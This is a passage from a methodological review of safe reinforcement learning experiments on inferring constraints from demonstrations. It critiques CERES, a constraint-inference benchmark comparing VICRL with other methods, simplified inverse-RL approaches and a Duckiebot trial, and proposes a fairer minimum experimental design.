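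### The CERES experiments

Pham and colleagues first tested the constraint network in the fixed maze. They trained it on the labelled examples, then trained PPO agents with and without its limits. The constrained agent started with a higher reward because it avoided collisions, and it also finished with a higher reward.

Pham and colleagues report rewards but no separate count of violations. Since a collision costs 10 points, the reward does contain some information about safety. A successful episode earns at most 10 and a failed one at most −10, so if $R$ is the average reward per episode and $q$ the share of episodes that end in failure,

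$$R \le 10(1-q) - 10q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le \frac{10-R}{20}.$$

An average reward of 9 therefore means that at most 5% of episodes end in failure. A moderate reward is much less informative. If we ignore the small distance term, a reward curve at 5.3 could come from an agent that reaches the target in 50 steps in 60% of episodes and runs out of time in the rest, or from one that finishes every episode in 20 steps but crashes in 22.5% of them.

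The constrained agent also had an advantage because its network had learned from 500 human trajectories in the same maze. Some of the labels, such as the reversed steps, mainly encouraged progress towards the target. A fairer comparison would give the unconstrained agent the same recordings, for instance by training it to copy the person before exploring. Training another constraint network without the reversed steps would show how much of the gain came from safety.

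The second set of experiments tested the full CERES algorithm, which finds its own examples, on mazes where the holes move in every episode. The four variants differed in whether the agent controlled its position or a force, and in whether the task policy received the full state or only information about the agent and the target. Pham and colleagues compared CERES with plain PPO in each variant, using the same training settings and random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the network's initial weights, so sharing seeds stops one method from getting luckier starting conditions.

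They report that CERES achieved higher rewards in fewer iterations, and they emphasize the variants with reduced observations. In those variants, only CERES has information about where the holes are, through its constraint network. PPO would do worse here even if the constraint network had learned only "don't step towards something close". The result is good evidence that one network can handle obstacles while another handles navigation, but weak evidence that CERES is a better learning algorithm.

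Comparing CERES on reduced observations with PPO on full observations would be fairer, because both systems would then receive the same inputs overall. Pham and colleagues remark that the full-observation tasks seemed difficult to learn. If so, dividing the inputs between two networks may make learning easier, which is a separate advantage from preventing accidents.

Each CERES iteration also includes recovery episodes, so methods compared after the same number of iterations have not had the same amount of experience. Crashes in those episodes don't appear in the task policy's reward, so the reward curves cannot show whether CERES reduced the total number of crashes.

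### A benchmark for inferred constraints

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduces a shared set of tests for inverse constraint learning. Liu and colleagues added known constraints to simulated tasks, trained agents to obey them, and used those agents as the demonstrators. A learned constraint can then be compared with the true one, which is impossible with recordings of human drivers because nobody knows the exact rules they follow. However, the trained agents are probably more consistent than human demonstrators would be.

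Five of the benchmark's tasks use simulated robots with a limit on position. In two more, a car drives among traffic recorded on German motorways, with either a speed limit of 40 metres per second or a minimum gap of 20 metres. Liu and colleagues chose the driving limits so that an agent unaware of them would break them, but one that knew them could still drive. Speed limits of 30 or 35 metres per second didn't work because the car was often already going faster when an episode started. With minimum gaps of 40 or 60 metres, even an agent that knew the rule did badly because it often left the road to keep its distance.

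The benchmark compares four methods: the method of Anwar and colleagues, its two earlier alternatives (the adaptation of GAIL and the plain classifier), and VICRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced in the same paper. VICRL infers a distribution over constraints, and the learner must satisfy constraints drawn from it. This makes the learner more cautious where the demonstrations leave the constraints uncertain.

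The table gives the average feasible reward, followed by the percentage of test episodes with a violation. Feasible reward is what the agent earns before it first breaks the constraint.

| Task | GAIL adaptation | Classifier | Anwar and colleagues | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,478 / 0% | 870 / 47% | 3,025 / 40% | 3,806 / 0% |
| Ant | 7,214 / 0% | 11,956 / 0% | 8,546 / 0% | 13,670 / 2% |
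| Pendulum | 0.9 / 100% | 5.7 / 58% | 1.0 / 73% | 6.6 / 39% |
| Walker | 28 / 0% | 49 / 0% | 127 / 19% | 93 / 7% |
| Swimmer | 578 / 42% | 142 / 84% | 64 / 88% | 191 / 59% |
| Motorway speed | −19.1 / 14% | −0.3 / 33% | 1.0 / 31% | −0.9 / 24% |
| Motorway gap | −17.0 / 19% | 3.8 / 33% | 2.2 / 41% | 4.6 / 31% |

VICRL earned the highest reward in four of the seven tasks. Its violation rate averaged 23% across all seven, only slightly lower than the GAIL adaptation's 25%. But the GAIL adaptation's rates were low on the motorway partly because it drove off the road far more often than the other methods, and leaving the road doesn't count as breaking the speed or distance rule. With the walker, it had no violations and the lowest reward of the four methods.

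The pendulum scores are poor in absolute terms. The task is to balance a pole on a cart for up to 100 steps, and the reward is higher on the left, where the forbidden region begins. A cart that balanced on the right for the whole episode would earn 0.1 per step, or 10 in total, without breaking the constraint. All four methods earned less than 10 on average.

Liu and colleagues mark many differences from VICRL as statistically significant. However, they applied the significance test to repeated runs of trained policies, one training seed at a time, and averaged the p-values. This can show that two particular trained networks behave differently, but not that the better method would win again after retraining. They trained each method with five seeds on the robot tasks and three on the motorway tasks, and the results varied widely. For example, VICRL's average of 93 for the walker has a standard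 deviation of 94.

In small grid worlds, where the researchers could inspect the whole inferred constraint, most of the methods produced policies that matched the expert well, but the inferred constraints differed significantly from the true ones and usually forbade too much. An agent can therefore score well on both reward and violations while its constraint is wrong in places that the task doesn't require it to visit. Only held-out examples or a new reward would reveal those errors.

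Liu and colleagues also mixed trajectories that broke the constraint into the half-cheetah demonstrations. Violations rose and rewards fell as the share of these trajectories grew from 20% to 80%. Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust, though its performance dropped sharply at 80%.

### Whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is enough

Apart from the GAIL adaptation, which builds its penalty directly into the reward, the benchmark's methods solve a nested problem. They choose a cost function, and for each choice they train a policy with a Lagrangian weight $\lambda$ that they adjust until the policy obeys the constraint. In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth asked in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* whether the weight is necessary. They prove that, if multiplying any candidate cost function by a nonnegative number always gives another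 candidate,

$$\max_{c}\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\min_{\pi}\big[J(\pi_E, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi, r-\lambda c)\big] = \max_{c}\min_{\pi}\big[J(\pi_E, r-c) - J(\pi, r-c)\big].$$

A cost of 0.5 with a weight of 4 has the same effect as a cost of 2 with a weight of 1, so a method that can learn a cost of 2 doesn't need the weight. Without the weight, the method is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that it learns a correction to a known reward instead of a whole reward. The network's output must have no upper limit, which rules out the usual classifier with outputs between 0 and 1.

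Hugessen and colleagues tested this on the benchmark's five robot tasks, with five seeds and 5 million steps per run. Their basic version had significantly fewer violations than the method of Anwar and colleagues on three of four summary statistics, but its gains in reward were not always significant. An improved version earned significantly more reward on all four statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three. The most useful change was to stop clipping the learned costs and instead penalize large costs on the expert's steps, where the cost should be zero.

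The results for individual tasks are less clear. Hugessen and colleagues tried five variants, and in three of the five tasks at least one variant clearly earned more than the older method without clearly worse violations. Such a result is more likely to occur by chance when the best of five variants is picked after seeing the results. When some of the half-cheetah's demonstration trajectories violated the constraint, the improved version earned significantly more only if the share of violating trajectories was 20%.

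The comparison also changes the reinforcement learning algorithm along with the method, because Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with SAC while the benchmark's implementation uses PPO. They tried to run the older method with SAC too, but none of six settings worked consistently. They therefore claim only that the simpler approach can compete, not that it is better in general.

Lindner and colleagues are more pessimistic about inverse reinforcement learning. They prove that it cannot guarantee safety when the demonstrators' rewards are unknown. Hugessen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming the reward is known. Their tests are also well suited to penalties, because a large enough penalty will keep a robot out of a forbidden region. The earlier example of a limit on how often an agent may drive fast would be a harder test.

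Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the same simplification in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and concluded that it makes the problem easier but worsens transfer to new environments. As with the penalties discussed earlier, a correction that deters an agent under one reward may be too small under another. Hugessen and colleagues propose keeping the learned cost but calculating its weight again for each new task. They argue that nothing is then lost, but they did not test this on a new task. The 2025 paper shares three authors with the benchmark, including its lead author, so it isn't an independent check on the benchmark's approach.

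The SafeQIL experiments from 2026 tested VICRL without its inventors' involvement, and VICRL incurred safety costs in all four tasks. But Papadopoulos and Vouros were comparing it with their own method, and researchers usually have more practice at tuning their own method than a rival's.

### A test on a physical robot

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a blog post from the group behind the simplified method, describes a trial with a Duckiebot, a small robot car that drives on model roads. The reward was for speed, and the unknown constraint was to stay in the right-hand lane. A program with access to the exact lane positions supplied the demonstrations.

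In simulation, the group trained four kinds of policy for 4 million steps with three seeds each. A policy trained on a hand-designed reward and one trained on a reward inferred entirely from the demonstrations both stayed in the lane fairly well, but they barely moved. A policy rewarded only for speed drove well but often left the lane. The policy with the learned constraint also drove well, and on the larger track it spent nearly twice as much time in the lane as the speed-only policy. It still spent less time there than the two policies that barely moved, so a ranking by time in lane would have put those two first.

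The group then ran the policy from the best seed on a real Duckiebot, which completed a few laps, but they give no measurements from the real track. All training took place in simulation, so the trial shows that the policy could transfer to a real robot, but it didn't test whether a learned constraint can protect the robot during training.

### A minimum test

A convincing experiment needs at least four versions of the same agent. One trains with no constraint, one with the true constraint, one with a fixed penalty for violations, and one with the learned constraint. The next table adds two invented rows to the example at the start of this section.

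| Version | Violations in training | Targets reached in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3,500 | 95 |
| Fixed penalty | 1,200 | 90 |
| True constraint | 0 | 97 |
| Learned constraint | 180 | 92 |

The learned constraint prevents 95% of the violations that happen without one. Comparing it with the true constraint shows that the model's errors account for 180 violations and perhaps a few missed targets. If the agent had also performed badly with the true constraint, the problem would be in the projection or the task, and a more accurate model wouldn't help. For an agent with momentum, the true constraint has to exclude states from which a collision is unavoidable, as well as collisions themselves, or the agent will still crash.

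Comparing against a fixed penalty shows whether a much simpler method would have been enough. A researcher has to tune the penalty properly for the comparison to be fair, and should report how many violations occurred during tuning. If tuning took five training runs with 1,200 violations each, the total is 6,000.

The same accounting applies to the learned constraint. If its labels came from a recovery policy that crashed 2,000 times, training caused 2,180 violations, and the reduction is 38% instead of 95%. The count should include violations of the true constraint by every policy that acts in the environment, starting at the first step. Equal experience means the same total number of steps, including recovery episodes and demonstrations. All versions should also receive the same observations, so that none has an advantage like the one CERES had with reduced observations.

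Each version should run with the same seeds, and the report should give every seed's result as well as the average. If two methods are equally good, the first still has a 1 in 8 chance of beating the second on every seed when there are three seeds, and a 1 in 32 chance when there are five.

Finally, the researcher should freeze the learned constraint and train new agents with a different reward, again comparing them with agents trained under the true constraint and under none. If the new agents often violate the true constraint, the learned one has missed hazards that the old task gave no reason to approach. If they stay safe but can't reach targets that agents trained under the true constraint reach, the learned constraint likely forbids some safe behavior.
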